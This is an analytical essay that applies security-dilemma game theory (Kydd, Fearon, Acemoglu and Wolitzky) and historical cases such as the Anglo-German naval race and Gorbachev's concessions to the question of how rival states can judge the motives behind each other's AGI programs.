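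The observer may also misjudge what the rival did. In *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, the economists Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024) study a game in which peaceful states always act peacefully, but their rivals sometimes mistake these acts for hostile ones. The same formula applies, with the chance of a mistake replacing the share of security seekers that build. An observer who would misread 60 percent of peaceful acts should also raise its estimate only from 30 to 42 percent when it thinks it sees hostility. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that such mistakes are more likely when military activity is hard to observe, as in covert or cyber operations, and when the two sides share little history or culture.

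### Why a state must guess what its rival believes

To judge a build-up using Bayes' rule, a security-seeking state needs to know how often a peaceful rival would build. In Kydd's model, a peaceful rival builds only if it is fearful, so this depends on how likely the rival is to fear the state. Kydd therefore gives each state one estimate of whether its rival is greedy and another of whether its rival is fearful. He acknowledges that this complicates the game but argues that the logic of the spiral model requires it.

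A state's estimate of its rival's fear depends on its own motives. Suppose each side receives a private message about the other's motives that is right 80 percent of the time. A security-seeking state knows that an accurate message would show it to be security-seeking, so it sees only a 20 percent chance that its rival is fearful. A greedy state knows that an accurate message would reveal its greed, so it sees an 80 percent chance. If the public estimate of greed is again 30 percent, a state's own estimate changes as follows after it receives its private message and then sees the rival's build-up.

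| Type of the observing state | Estimate that the rival is greedy, after the private message | The same estimate, after the rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Security-seeking, trusting | 10% | 35% |
| Greedy, trusting | 10% | 12% |
| Security-seeking, fearful | 63% | 90% |
| Greedy, fearful | 63% | 68% |

The security-seeking state reacts much more strongly than the greedy state to the same evidence. It poses no threat and expects the rival's intelligence service to have found that out, so it can think of few innocent reasons for the rival to arm. The greedy state assumes that the rival foresees its aggression and has armed in response.

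A government that seeks only security may assume that its rival knows this, and so read the rival's build-up as a sign of greed. Jervis's spiral model treats similar reasoning as a misperception. In Kydd's game, the reasoning is sound as long as the government is right about how well its rival can judge its motives. The government errs when it overrates the rival's knowledge. If the rival's information about those motives were right only 55 percent of the time, a security-seeking government should see a 45 percent chance that the rival was fearful, and a build-up would be much weaker evidence of greed. A government alarmed by a foreign AGI program should therefore ask what the other side's analysts know about its intentions and how they learned it.

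Two governments can misread each other at the same time. Acemoglu and Wolitzky describe the 2022 Shangri-La Dialogue, an annual security conference in Asia. The American defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, said there that American policy on Taiwan had not changed but China's had. His Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, said that Taiwan's independence movement and "outside forces" were changing the status quo. When Wei promised to "fight to the very end" if Taiwan seceded, Americans heard an escalation, while the Chinese side thought he was restating settled policy. Each side treated its own conduct as the baseline and assumed that the other side saw it the same way.

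The 60 percent in the first example is higher than faulty intelligence alone could produce in Kydd's model. Intelligence in the model is right more often than wrong, so a security-seeking observer would expect its peaceful rival to be fearful less than half the time. But Kydd treats intelligence gathering as only one plausible source of fear, and a history of violence is another. Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite research finding that African regions exposed to conflict between 1400 and 1700 had more conflict after independence and less trust. That evidence concerns ethnic groups and may not apply to governments with professional intelligence services.

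### When suspicion becomes dangerous

A rise from 30 to 42 percent may matter a great deal or not at all, depending on what the observer stands to lose. Acemoglu and Wolitzky provide a simple way to work this out. They set the value of peace at 1 and the value of open conflict at 0. A state that acts aggressively against a rival that holds back gets g, which they call the first-strike advantage, and a security-seeking state values this less than peace. A state that holds back against an aggressive rival gets −l, a loss that they call the second-strike disadvantage. If a security-seeking state expects that a peaceful rival will hold back and a greedy one will not, it should hold back as long as its estimate of greed is no higher than

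(1 − g) / (1 − g + l)

If g is 0.5 and l is 1, the cutoff is one third. A state with an estimate of 30 percent holds back, but one with an estimate of 42 percent does not, so a build-up that raised the estimate from 30 to 42 percent would end cooperation even if the rival were peaceful and only frightened. If striking first brought less (g = 0.2) and being struck did less harm (l = 0.5), the cutoff would be about 62 percent and the same build-up would not end cooperation. Offense-defense theory makes the same prediction in words, and the formula lets a government ask how far its estimate is from the cutoff.

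Two rivals can end up in conflict even if only one distrusts the other. Suppose everyone knows the United States is harmless, but American suspicion of China is above the cutoff and China knows it. The United States will act aggressively because it fears China. China does not doubt American motives, but it expects the aggression, so it acts aggressively too. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that conflict is then the only equilibrium in their one-round game with simultaneous moves.

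They find that peace is easier to sustain if one state moves first and the other watches before responding, provided the second state rarely mistakes a peaceful move for a hostile one. With g at 0.5 and l at 1, the chance of a mistake has to be below 25 percent. Above that, the first state has too much reason to worry that its restraint will go unrecognized.

### When fearful states can refrain

Kydd also finds conditions under which fearful security seekers refrain from building, as trusting ones do. Only greedy states then build, as in the top row of the first table, so an observer can tell them from security seekers perfectly after one round. But this requires a fearful state to leave itself exposed to a rival it thinks is probably greedy.

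A simplified version of its choice leaves out much of Kydd's game but keeps the main considerations. Let p be the state's estimate that its rival is greedy. Building costs c. If the rival is greedy, the state suffers an extra harm d by being unarmed. If the rival is peaceful, building frightens it and causes a harm r. The state does better to refrain if

c + (1 − p) × r > p × d

The fearful security seeker in the earlier example put the chance that its rival was greedy at 63 percent. If arms cost almost nothing, it should refrain from arming only if frightening a peaceful rival would do at least about 1.7 times as much harm as facing a greedy one unarmed. Few governments would think that. The more arms cost, the lower this ratio needs to be.

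Kydd concludes that weak states, and states for which arms races would be expensive and war destructive, are especially likely to signal benign intentions by not building up. The inequality helps explain why. A weak state gains little protection from building because a much stronger greedy rival would probably defeat it anyway, so d is small. It also has more to fear from alarming a strong neighbor that might strike first, so r is large. An expensive arms race raises c. The prospect of a destructive war raises r and may also deter a greedy rival from attacking an unarmed state.

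If a build-up cost so much that even greedy states refrained, restraint would reveal nothing about motives, and deliberate reassurance would not work. The United States and China are the strongest AI rivals, so on Kydd's reasoning either is less likely to hold back than a smaller power with the same motives. By itself, their failure to hold back is therefore weaker evidence of greed than it would be if both were weak.

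### The Anglo-German naval race

Kydd illustrates his argument with the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War. *The Security Dilemma and the Causes of World War I*, a student essay in Fresh Writing, recounts that the German parliament passed laws in 1898 and 1900 committing the country to a long-term expansion of its fleet. Relations between the two countries steadily worsened over the next decade. Sir Edward Grey, Britain's foreign secretary at the time, later argued that each side in Europe had interpreted the other's arms purchases as hostile, and that this intensified the arms race and the formation of alliances.

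British alarm at Germany's fleet was not necessarily a psychological error. If a greedy Germany was more likely than a peaceful one to build a large battle fleet, Britain was right to grow more suspicious, whatever Germany's motives were. How much more suspicious it should have become depends on how many peaceful powers would have done the same. Captain Benigno Alcántara Gil of the Dominican Republic Navy points out that the United States, France, Russia, Japan, Argentina, Brazil and Chile were also expanding or modernizing their navies. Naval building by itself was therefore weak evidence of greed.

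Alcántara Gil nevertheless thinks that Germany's aims were aggressive. He cites the Kaiser's *Weltpolitik*, or "world policy", and the violation of Belgian neutrality in 1914. Historians can use both as evidence, but during the naval race in 1909 the British cabinet could have known only about *Weltpolitik*.

Germany had reasons to be afraid, including Britain's fear of Germany. Kydd cites work by the historian Jonathan Steinberg on what he called the Copenhagen complex. In 1807 the Royal Navy had bombarded Copenhagen and seized the Danish fleet to keep it out of Napoleon's hands, and German leaders worried that Britain would destroy their fleet in the same way before it grew strong enough to defend itself. They were considering both what Britain believed and what it might do first, and in Kydd's model, war between security seekers requires both considerations.

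German attempts to calm British fears with words failed. In 1907 Kaiser Wilhelm II told a reporter from the *Daily Telegraph* that he had given the British their winning strategy in the Boer War, and that he was building his navy against the Japanese. Kydd calls these claims preposterous and notes that they worsened relations and set off a political crisis in Germany. Even a more plausible denial would have been weak evidence, because a greedy ruler would have made it too.

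During the naval scare of 1909, ministers and members of Britain's governing Liberal Party disagreed over how many battleships to build in response. Those who wanted fewer lost, and Britain ordered eight. Kydd's game cannot represent this kind of dispute because it treats a state as one actor with one estimate. The scare is closer to Glaser's account, in which a build-up strengthens hard-liners in the other state.

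Kydd notes that many historians see aggressive motives in the continental powers before 1914, and for Germany he cites Fritz Fischer's work on its war aims. If Fischer was right, the naval race was a case of justified suspicion, not of two peaceful states frightening each other. The land arms race between the continental alliances also contributed more directly to the outbreak of war. The naval race is therefore stronger evidence that a build-up can raise suspicion than that such suspicion caused the war.

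### Later models with more rounds and more types

Kydd allowed only one round of arming, and he thought that more rounds would complicate the game without adding much insight into spirals. In the draft paper *Arming and Arms Races*, Fearon (2011) argues that single-round games are poorly suited to studying how arms races develop and when they stop. In his own model, states choose in each period whether to build and whether to attack, and their arms accumulate.

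When two states are of the same type and both know it, they build until neither could win by arming once more while the other did not. If an attacker needs three times the defender's arms to win, the states stop after one round. If it needs only one and a half times as many, they stop after three. The race is expensive but usually ends in peace, and failing to race is more dangerous. War can still break out at the start if the states expect the race to cost more than fighting.

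Fearon then briefly considers states that can't see each other's types, in a special case where one further round of arming would make even two greedy states stable. Greedy states always build. A security seeker builds if it thinks the probability that the other state is greedy is above a threshold, which falls as arms become cheaper or attack becomes easier. Using figures from one of his numerical examples, the threshold is about 13 percent. If each state's estimate were 30 percent, both types would build, so seeing a rival build would not change the estimate. It would remain at 30 percent, as in the bottom row of the first table, and there would be no spiral of hostility.

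In this version, if states can detect a build-up quickly, each round of arming is small and cheap, so security seekers have less reason to hold back. Inspections would then make peace safer but make it harder to tell greedy states from security seekers. Fearon also finds that the dilemma disappears if arms are free, since a security seeker should then arm. To argue for holding back, one would have to show that arming itself raises the risk of war, as it can with Kydd's first-strike advantage.

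Another of Fearon's results undermines the premise that greedy states always build. He pairs a greedy state with a security seeker and lets each know the other's type. The security seeker has to arm to deter an attack, but the greedy state has no use for a large army if it expects the security seeker to match it. In his numerical examples, the race ends more than 97 percent of the time with the security seeker armed and the greedy state not. An observer who applied Kydd's inference to this pair would mistake the security seeker for the greedy state. The result shows that an observer has to consider what a greedy state would gain by building against its particular rival. It does not show that greedy states usually build less, because the model leaves out other reasons for them to arm, such as the domestic usefulness of militarism.

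Dividing states into greedy and security-seeking types is also a simplification. Balsgaard's doctoral thesis in economics, *Arms Races and War* (2016), uses a continuous range of types instead and has states decide repeatedly whether to acquire nuclear weapons. Unlike Kydd, he leaves out the decision to attack. A state in his model fears falling behind, but it also fears setting off a race that it would otherwise have avoided. The second fear can restrain even aggressive states, and Balsgaard offers this as a reason why so few countries have built nuclear weapons.

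He also finds that cooperation becomes less likely as the share of pacifist states rises. Pacifists never arm, so an aggressive state that expects to meet one can build up without provoking a response. In a single-round game, more pacifists would reduce mistrust and make a race less likely. Which result applies to AGI depends on whether a state that held back could still catch up. If an early lead would be decisive, a threat to respond later would not deter a rival, and the single-round result applies better.

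In a 2005 book, Kydd argued that tragic spirals between security seekers were probably a small proportion of all conflicts, especially as information improved. Acemoglu and Wolitzky repeat their game many times and find that this need not hold. Two peaceful states do eventually learn each other's types and cooperate if both sides can see when one has misread the other.

If a state cannot see how its rival interpreted its peaceful move, and then meets hostility, it cannot tell whether the rival misunderstood the move or is greedy. A single mistake can then lock two peaceful states into conflict, and the chance of this can remain substantial even when mistakes are very rare. Acemoglu and Wolitzky assume that states care only about the present round, so they have no reason to test a rival by making a peaceful move at a short-term loss. Their result still suggests that more accurate intelligence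 would not fully solve the problem. Each government also has to find out how the other has interpreted its conduct, and intelligence services usually keep those assessments secret.

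## Can a security-seeking state prove that it is one?

A government that learns its rival suspects it of greed can try to change the rival's mind. Denials are rarely convincing, as the Kaiser found. Refusing to arm is more convincing, but a frightened state may consider it too dangerous. In later work that covers concessions of every size, Kydd concluded that two security-seeking states can always find some that will reassure each other, however little they trust each other at the start.

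### How much trust cooperation takes

Kydd set out this argument in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) and expanded it in his 2005 book, *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*. By trust he means a state's estimate of the chance that its rival would rather return cooperation than exploit it. He calls a rival with that preference trustworthy, which in effect means security-seeking. A government that thinks there is a 30 percent chance its rival is greedy has trust of 70 percent. Cooperation that rests only on fear of retaliation does not require trust.

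Suppose a security-seeking state values the four possible outcomes as follows.

| | Rival cooperates | Rival competes |
|---|---|---|
| The state cooperates | 10 | 0 |
| The state competes | 7 | 3 |

Let t be its trust, and assume that a trustworthy rival will cooperate and a greedy one will compete. If the state cooperates, it can expect 10t. If it competes, it can expect 7t + 3(1 − t). Cooperating is at least as good if

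10t ≥ 7t + 3(1 − t)

This holds if t is at least 0.50, which is the state's trust threshold. If exploitation would leave the state with −6 instead of 0, the condition becomes

10t − 6(1 − t) ≥ 7t + 3(1 − t)

and the threshold is 0.75. If exploitation left the state with −54, it would need trust of 95 percent. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's cutoff for suspicion is the same calculation with the chance of greed in place of trust.

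The rival makes the same calculation, so a security seeker also needs to be trusted. Even two states that trust each other can fail to cooperate if each expects the other to compete, because competing is then the best reply for both. Yoder and Haynes (2020) note in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* that Kydd sets this outcome aside as unrealistic, because two trusting states have every reason to settle on the result they both prefer.

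### Choosing the size of a concession

Game theorists use the term "cheap talk" for denials like the Kaiser's, since a greedy ruler could make them just as easily. To increase its rival's trust, a security-seeking state needs a "costly signal", an act that a greedy state would lose too much by copying.

Suppose that a rival's trust is worth 5 to each type, and that a security seeker gives up 3 by making a concession while a greedy state gives up 6. Only the security seeker concedes, because it gains 2 and the greedy state would lose 1. A rival that sees the concession can then be confident that it faces a security seeker. But a greedy state may value trust more highly, since a trusting rival lowers its guard. If trust is worth 8 to the greedy state, it gains 2 by conceding, so both types concede and the rival can't use the concession to tell them apart.

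The concession must be neither too small nor too large. If it were half as large, the security seeker would lose 1.5 and the greedy state 3, and both would make it even if each valued trust at only 5. If it were twice as large, they would lose 6 and 12, and neither would make it. If the greedy state values trust at 8, the security seeker can make a concession 1.5 times as large, losing 4.5 where the greedy state would lose 9. But if the greedy state values trust at more than 10, no size works, because the security seeker would lose more than 5 on any concession large enough to deter the greedy state.

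Kydd's model explains why the same act costs the two types different amounts. Two states meet twice, over an early issue and then over the main one. Both types suffer equally if their rival exploits them, but only a greedy state gives up something it wanted by not exploiting its rival. Suppose a security seeker has the payoffs in the table above, while a greedy state gets 10 from exploiting a cooperator and 7 from mutual cooperation. If the early issue is as important as the main one, cooperating on it costs a greedy state 3 whatever its rival does, because it gets 7 instead of 10 or 0 instead of 3. A security seeker also loses 3 if its rival competes, but it gains 3 if its rival cooperates. With trust of 30 percent, its expected cost is

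0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 3 = 1.2

Winning the rival's trust before the main issue is worth the same to both types. There is a 30 percent chance that the rival is a security seeker that will then cooperate, which brings the state 10 instead of 3, so trust is worth 0.3 × 7 = 2.1. A greedy state will refuse to cooperate early if the early issue is more than 0.70 times as important as the main one (2.1 / 3). A security seeker will cooperate unless the early issue is more than 1.75 times as important (2.1 / 1.2). Early cooperation identifies a security seeker when the early issue's relative importance is between those two figures. The range depends on how much the two states trust each other at the start.

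| Trust at the start | Smallest early issue that reveals a security seeker | Largest |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| 20% | 0.47 | 0.78 |
| 30% | 0.70 | 1.75 |
| 40% | 0.93 | 4.67 |

Greedy states copy a gesture that is too small at least some of the time so they can exploit their rival later, and no state risks one that is too large. Some workable range between these exists at every level of trust above zero, so Kydd could write that security seekers can reassure each other "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". They start with something small and move on to larger matters. When trust is above 50 percent, security seekers would cooperate on the main issue without any signal.

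The table also shows how hard this could be in practice. At 10 percent trust, a government has to find an issue between 23 and 29 percent as important as the main one, and a real dispute may not include one. The ranges for 10 and 20 percent trust do not overlap, so a government that misjudges the level of mistrust may choose a gesture that is too small to be convincing or too dangerous to make. The range also narrows when being exploited would do more damage. At 30 percent trust, if exploitation left either type with −6 instead of 0, the early issue would have to be between 29 and 39 percent as important as the main one.

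Kydd's central result in 2000 was that reassurance is possible if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. This condition can fail if a greedy state gains enough from exploiting a cooperative rival. Suppose that gain were 20 instead of 10. At 10 percent trust, the greedy state would copy any gesture on an issue up to about 0.4 times as important as the main one, while a security seeker would make gestures only up to about 0.3, so no early issue could tell them apart. If a lead in AI would be decisive, as Hendrycks and colleagues believe, it could be worth this much to a greedy state, and a modest concession by Washington or Beijing would reveal little about its motives.

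### Gorbachev's concessions

Kydd first defended his optimism in a 1997 article, *Sheep in Sheep's Clothing: Why Security Seekers Do Not Fight Each Other*. Yoder and Haynes cite it for two kinds of signal. A state can limit its own military power, or its leaders can publicly commit to a peaceful ideology before a domestic audience that would punish them for abandoning it. A greedy state loses its chance to expand as soon as it limits its military power, whereas leaders who profess a peaceful ideology are punished only if they abandon it. Professing one should therefore be more convincing from a government that has to answer to its public.

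If security seekers can usually identify each other, a long and bitter rivalry suggests that at least one side is greedy. In his 2005 book, Kydd read the start of the Cold War this way, with an initially trusting United States that wanted security facing a suspicious and potentially expansionist Soviet Union. He attributed the end of the Cold War to a change in Soviet preferences and to the signals that convinced Americans of that change.

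Walsh (2007), in *Do States Play Signaling Games?*, summarizes Kydd's evidence. After Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, he proposed an end to nuclear testing and to the deployment of intermediate-range missiles. These proposals were neither costly nor risky, and they had little effect on what Americans thought of Soviet motives. Four later moves had much more:

- Gorbachev accepted the American "zero option", which would eliminate intermediate-range nuclear missiles.
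- He withdrew Soviet forces from Afghanistan.
- He cut conventional forces unilaterally.
- He let anti-Communist revolutions succeed in eastern Europe.

Kydd looked for changes of opinion among political leaders, commentators and analysts, and in newspaper editorials. He found growing trust across the political spectrum, from the liberal left to conservatives such as President Reagan and his secretary of state, George Shultz.

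The missile agreement became the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. Kieninger writes that it covered missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers, and that the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them by June 1991. Declassified records of the talks, published by the National Security Archive (2019), show that the Soviet side made most of the proposals for even more intrusive inspections and deeper cuts. Inspections made the treaty a stronger signal, because a greedy state that planned to cheat would have had more to lose by accepting them.

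A 1987 Los Angeles Times commentary, *Gorbachev's European Gamble*, offered another explanation. It held that Gorbachev hoped his concessions would strengthen anti-nuclear movements in western Europe and help his campaign against NATO's nuclear deterrent. Some in the West feared that removing the missiles would erode the rest of that deterrent. A greedy Soviet Union with such hopes might have gained more from the treaty than it lost in missiles, as in the example where a greedy state values trust at 8 and loses 6 by making a concession. The retreat from eastern Europe is harder to explain this way, because a state bent on expansion is unlikely to give up territory it already dominates in the hope of a better opening later.

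Kydd used his models to decide what kind of historical evidence to look for. He did not present his historical chapters as tests of the theory. In the models, several patterns of behavior can be in equilibrium under the same conditions, so almost any history will fit one of them. The models also cannot explain why Soviet preferences changed, because a game takes its players' preferences as given.

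Walsh's objection concerns domestic politics, which Kydd's later model also leaves out. Washington responded warmly to Gorbachev on political matters and agreed to restructure NATO in a way that would reassure Moscow. It was much less generous with economic help, which Walsh says was arguably more important to the Soviet Union and the new governments of eastern Europe. Democrats in Congress wanted to offer more, but the Bush administration blocked them.

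Walsh distinguishes disagreements about beliefs from disagreements about preferences. Hawks and doves begin with different estimates of a rival, and steady costly signals should bring those estimates closer together, but no signal from abroad will settle a domestic quarrel over who pays for the response. His argument is therefore largely consistent with Kydd's account of how trust grows, though it shows that trust may gain a state less than it hoped. A government that convinced a rival's analysts that its AGI program was defensive could still get little in return if a legislature or ministry in the rival state stood to lose from cooperation.

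### Rosato's doubts

Sebastian Rosato, a political scientist at Notre Dame, argues that states cannot learn this much. In *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (2014), he contends that neither a state's domestic characteristics nor its behavior is a reliable basis for judging its intentions, so competition will remain the norm. He applied this argument in a policy brief, *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*.

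Yoder and Haynes call Rosato's objection to costly signals, which the political scientist Evan Montgomery shares, a "Goldilocks problem". When a state feels insecure, any gesture large enough to be convincing is too dangerous even for a security seeker. When exploitation is difficult, the gesture is safe, but a greedy state will make it too and wait for a better moment to expand. Rosato doubts that real-world conditions are often, if ever, just right. Kydd argues in his 2005 book that a state can choose the size of its gesture, and that some size will always work.

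*Correspondence* (Glaser, Kydd and colleagues, 2015) contains letters from Glaser and Kydd, whose theories Rosato had challenged, and from Mark Haas and John Owen, along with Rosato's answer. Rosato has since returned to the subject in a book, *Intentions in Great Power Politics: Uncertainty and the Roots of Conflict* (2021).

In their other work, Rosato, Glaser and Kydd disagree about what a state can learn about its rival and how much it needs to know. Rosato says that great powers cannot reach confident conclusions about each other. Even if he is right, competition may not follow, because a government with a trust threshold of 0.50 or 0.75 can cooperate sensibly while it has serious doubts. His conclusion becomes much more persuasive if exploitation would be ruinous, because the threshold then approaches certainty and even good evidence may not meet it.

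Formal models give Rosato little support. Yoder and Haynes mention a model that Acharya and Ramsay present as a defense of the pessimistic view, but it allows states to communicate only by cheap talk. Governments may still behave as pessimists expect because the people who run them are not fully rational.

### An experiment with Kydd's game

Yoder and Haynes tested this by paying people to play Kydd's game. They recruited 321 participants at Purdue University, nearly all undergraduates, for 18 sessions of 24 to 43 games each. They paired the players at random and gave each the preferences of a security seeker or a greedy state. Players knew their own type and the chance that their partner was a security seeker, which was one third, one half or two thirds.

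Each game had an early round and a main round. In the main round, a security seeker earned $1 for mutual cooperation, $0.67 for exploiting a cooperator, $0.33 for mutual competition and nothing if the partner exploited it. These payoffs also produce a trust threshold of 0.50. The stakes in the early round ranged from 0.2 to 2 times those in the main round. Between rounds, players learned what their partner had done, guessed the partner's type for a $0.50 prize and reported how sure they were.

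As Kydd predicted, cooperative gestures became more informative as they became riskier. At the lowest early stakes, security seekers made fewer than 60 percent of the cooperative moves, so cooperation was weak evidence of a player's type. At the highest stakes they made nearly 85 percent, but they also cooperated much less often because the risk was greater. Pairs of security seekers were most likely to cooperate in the main round when the early stakes had been moderate.

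But they cooperated far less than the model predicted. It predicted that pairs of security seekers would always cooperate in the main round in 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes. Averaged across the three levels of trust, the share of pairs that did so peaked at just over 40 percent, at early stakes of 0.6. Even with the highest trust, it peaked at 54 percent. With the lowest trust, 60 to 80 percent of these pairs ended up in conflict at stakes in the middle of the range. The results gave the least support to Kydd's claim that reassurance works at any level of trust, since players who began with less trust succeeded in reassuring each other much less often.

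Security seekers refused to cooperate in the early round 43.4 percent of the time when cooperating would have been better for them, given how the other players actually behaved. With high trust and early stakes of 0.6, a security seeker could expect to earn $0.91 over the game by cooperating early and $0.65 by refusing. After seeing their partner cooperate, those who had refused raised their estimate that the partner was a security seeker by about 19 percentage points on average, compared with 25 points for those who had cooperated. They guessed their partner's type correctly 65 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for cooperators.

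Yoder and Haynes conclude that worst-case thinking is a trait of some people, not a rational response to an uncertain world. Whether a signal succeeds would then depend partly on who governs the state that receives it. They find signs of the trait in both Washington and Beijing. They write that the first Trump administration was highly confident that China was hostile, although experts disagreed. They also cite Alastair Iain Johnston's argument that Chinese strategic culture encouraged competitive behavior in the twentieth century.

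The results may not carry over to governments. Officials have experience, advisers and time that students lack, and Yoder and Haynes accept that policymakers might come closer to the model's predictions. They also note that risk aversion may explain some of the players' caution. On the other hand, they chose conditions that favored cooperation, and the players knew the exact odds that their partner was a security seeker, which no government does. Each pair had only one early round, whereas Kydd's theory allows for a series of signals over time, as with Gorbachev, which might have persuaded players whom a single gesture did not.

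### Signals from nuclear programs

Nuclear technology provides evidence about real governments because, as with AI, observers have to infer what a program is for. The same plants can make fuel for reactors and material for bombs. Observers often get it wrong. In July 1972 an American diplomatic telegram reported that India had no current plans to develop nuclear weapons, and India exploded a nuclear device two years later. In October 2002 American intelligence judged that Iraq was continuing its weapons programs and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade, an error that contributed to a war.

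Fuhrmann (2015), in *How Leaders Assess Intentions Under Uncertainty*, a conference paper, examined whether costly signals reduce such suspicions. A government's promise to keep its program peaceful is cheap talk, so he looked at three acts that should tell observers more:

- A public statement by a leader or minister that the country will build nuclear weapons, which invites sanctions or attack.
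- Ratification of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT), which opens a country's plants to inspection.
- Heavy investment in nuclear power stations, which a government interested only in bombs would have less reason to pay for.

Fuhrmann could not observe leaders' beliefs, so he used military disputes as a stand-in. He took countries that could produce bomb material but had not openly tested a weapon, and paired each one with its neighbors and the major powers for every year from 1945 to 2000. He then recorded whether the other state had started a dispute, from a threat up to a war. If peaceful signals work, countries that sent them should have faced fewer disputes.

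The raw figures fit this prediction. States were about twice as likely to face a dispute after announcing plans to build a bomb. NPT members were about 40 percent less likely to face one than non-members, and countries that had invested in nuclear energy were nearly 30 percent less likely. But these differences shrank once Fuhrmann controlled for military power, distance, trade, alliances, type of government and past disputes, and none was statistically significant. The same was true when he looked only at democracies, whose signals should be more believable because voters can punish broken promises.

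This is weaker evidence against costly signals than it may appear. The estimate for NPT membership has a wide margin of error, from a reduction of about 45 percent in the odds of a dispute to an increase of about 60 percent, so the original 40 percent difference is hard to rule out. Disputes are also an indirect measure of what states believe. A state may conclude that a neighbor wants the bomb and not confront it, or quarrel with a neighbor over something unrelated.

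To deal with the last problem, Fuhrmann also analyzed 40 cases in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. His coding rules had at first excluded 21 of them. After he restored several, the odds for NPT members were between a fifth and a quarter of those for non-members, but with so few cases the difference was not statistically significant. The treaty may have done more to protect countries from attack than the headline result suggests.

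Fuhrmann found a clearer pattern in leaders' backgrounds, which they cannot easily change. Nuclear-capable states led by former rebels, meaning people who had joined an uprising against their own government, were 67 percent more likely to face a dispute than similar states with other leaders. He suggests that foreign governments expect former rebels to break rules and take risks, and so assume that they want the bomb. That assumption may be reasonable, since he cites research that former rebels do behave more aggressively on average. But a security-seeking government with such a leader would have to overcome suspicion that its own conduct had not caused. Among states that were already rivals, neither the signals nor the leader's past made a detectable difference, though that sample was much smaller.

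Psychologists have long known that people interpret evidence in light of what they already believe. Keren Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) examines how leaders and intelligence services assess adversaries. Fuhrmann reports from Yarhi-Milo's 2014 book that decision-makers seize on information of doubtful value, including cheap talk, if it supports their view of the other side, and may dismiss a costly signal that contradicts it. Yarhi-Milo and Todd Hall have also studied the weight that leaders give to personal impressions. Fuhrmann's example is George W. Bush, who said after meeting Vladimir Putin in 2001 that he had looked him in the eye and found him trustworthy, though Putin had made no concession.

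## What evidence could reveal the motives behind a national AGI program?

A fact about a rival's AGI program, like a build-up in Kydd's model, is evidence of motive only if greedy states and security seekers are not equally likely to produce it. A leader who judges a rival by a look in the eye skips this comparison. Suppose an analyst in Washington or Beijing thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the other state is greedy, then learns that it hides its best models. If 80 percent of greedy states and 70 percent of security seekers would hide them, Bayes' rule raises the estimate only to 33 percent. If only 20 percent of security seekers would hide them, the estimate rises to 63 percent.

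An analyst can also learn from a sign that fails to appear, though how much depends on how common the sign is.

| Greedy states that show the sign | Security seekers that show it | Estimate if the sign appears | Estimate if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70% | 33% | 22% |
| 80% | 20% | 63% | 10% |
| 20% | 2% | 81% | 26% |

The bottom row might describe a demand that a neighbor give up territory or face an AI-enabled attack. Few states, whether greedy or security-seeking, would make such a demand, so its absence is weak evidence of either motive. If a government did make one, an analyst would have good reason to think that government greedy, because fear seldom explains such a threat.

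Five weak signs like the one in the top row would together raise the estimate from 30 to about 46 percent if they were independent, but such signs rarely are. A government that believes a lead in AGI would be decisive will spend heavily, guard its work, involve its military and talk about winning, whatever its motive. An analyst who treats these as four separate pieces of evidence overstates the evidence. Likewise, if the 30 percent already reflects the rival's past wars and territorial claims, an analyst who cites them again as a reason to distrust its AI program counts them twice.

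The most useful evidence is conduct that fear cannot explain, and AI makes such conduct hard to identify.

### Why AI's mixed uses blur the evidence

To learn why a rival is building something, an analyst usually has to find out first what it is for. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) applies the idea of distinguishability to technologies with both civilian and military uses. The two uses are easier to tell apart if the military version looks different, follows its own path of development, appears in different places, or takes a long time to make from the civilian one. Warships have large guns and heavy armor that merchant ships lack, so the naval powers could check compliance with the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 through their own intelligence services, without inspectors.

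The two scholars pair this with integration, meaning how widely a country's military and economy use the technology. Inspectors who visit a plant with one narrow purpose learn about little else, but if the technology is used throughout the economy and military, they may learn secrets unrelated to the agreement.

Arms control is hardest when a technology is both hard to distinguish and highly integrated, a combination Vaynman and Volpe call a "dead zone". They examined 24 weapon technologies, some in more than one period, and placed five cases in this zone, including cyber weapons, recent drones and spacecraft since 1970. States reached a treaty on only one of the five, biological weapons, and it has no verification arrangements.

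As spacecraft improved, their military and civilian uses became harder to tell apart. American intelligence had found Soviet satellites fairly easy to classify in the 1960s, but by the 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. In 1978 the Soviets repeatedly asked that a ban on anti-satellite weapons cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans answered that they would not use the shuttle as a weapon, but they struggled to devise a way for Moscow to verify this. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could disclose too much about American forces and civilian space systems.

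Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone too, so they warn that checking limits on it would require highly intrusive access. This is a projection, since AI was not among the 24 technologies they studied. It is more convincing about an AI system's purpose than about its existence, because a very large data center is hard to hide but its purpose may not be visible from outside. An American official drew the same distinction in 1967, writing that intelligence could often locate nuclear plants but usually could not determine what went on in them.

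Jacob Stokes makes a similar point in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He thinks AI is in many ways harder to monitor than nuclear weapons, according to *Se Cina vincesse corsa all'Ia?* (2026), an Italian press account in Il Quotidiano del Sud. An AGI program needs chips, data centers, energy, software and skilled staff, but these all have civilian uses too, so finding them does not prove that a secret program exists.

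Even a good sign of motive is weaker evidence when analysts have trouble telling attack programs from other programs. Suppose 80 percent of greedy states and 20 percent of security seekers would train their best models mainly for attack. An analyst who thought a state had a 30 percent chance of being greedy, and then saw clearly that it was training for attack, would raise that estimate to 63 percent. If analysts classify programs correctly only 60 percent of the time, they will report an attack program in 56 percent of greedy states and 44 percent of security seekers. Such a report should raise the estimate only to 35 percent. At 90 percent accuracy, it should raise the estimate to 55 percent.

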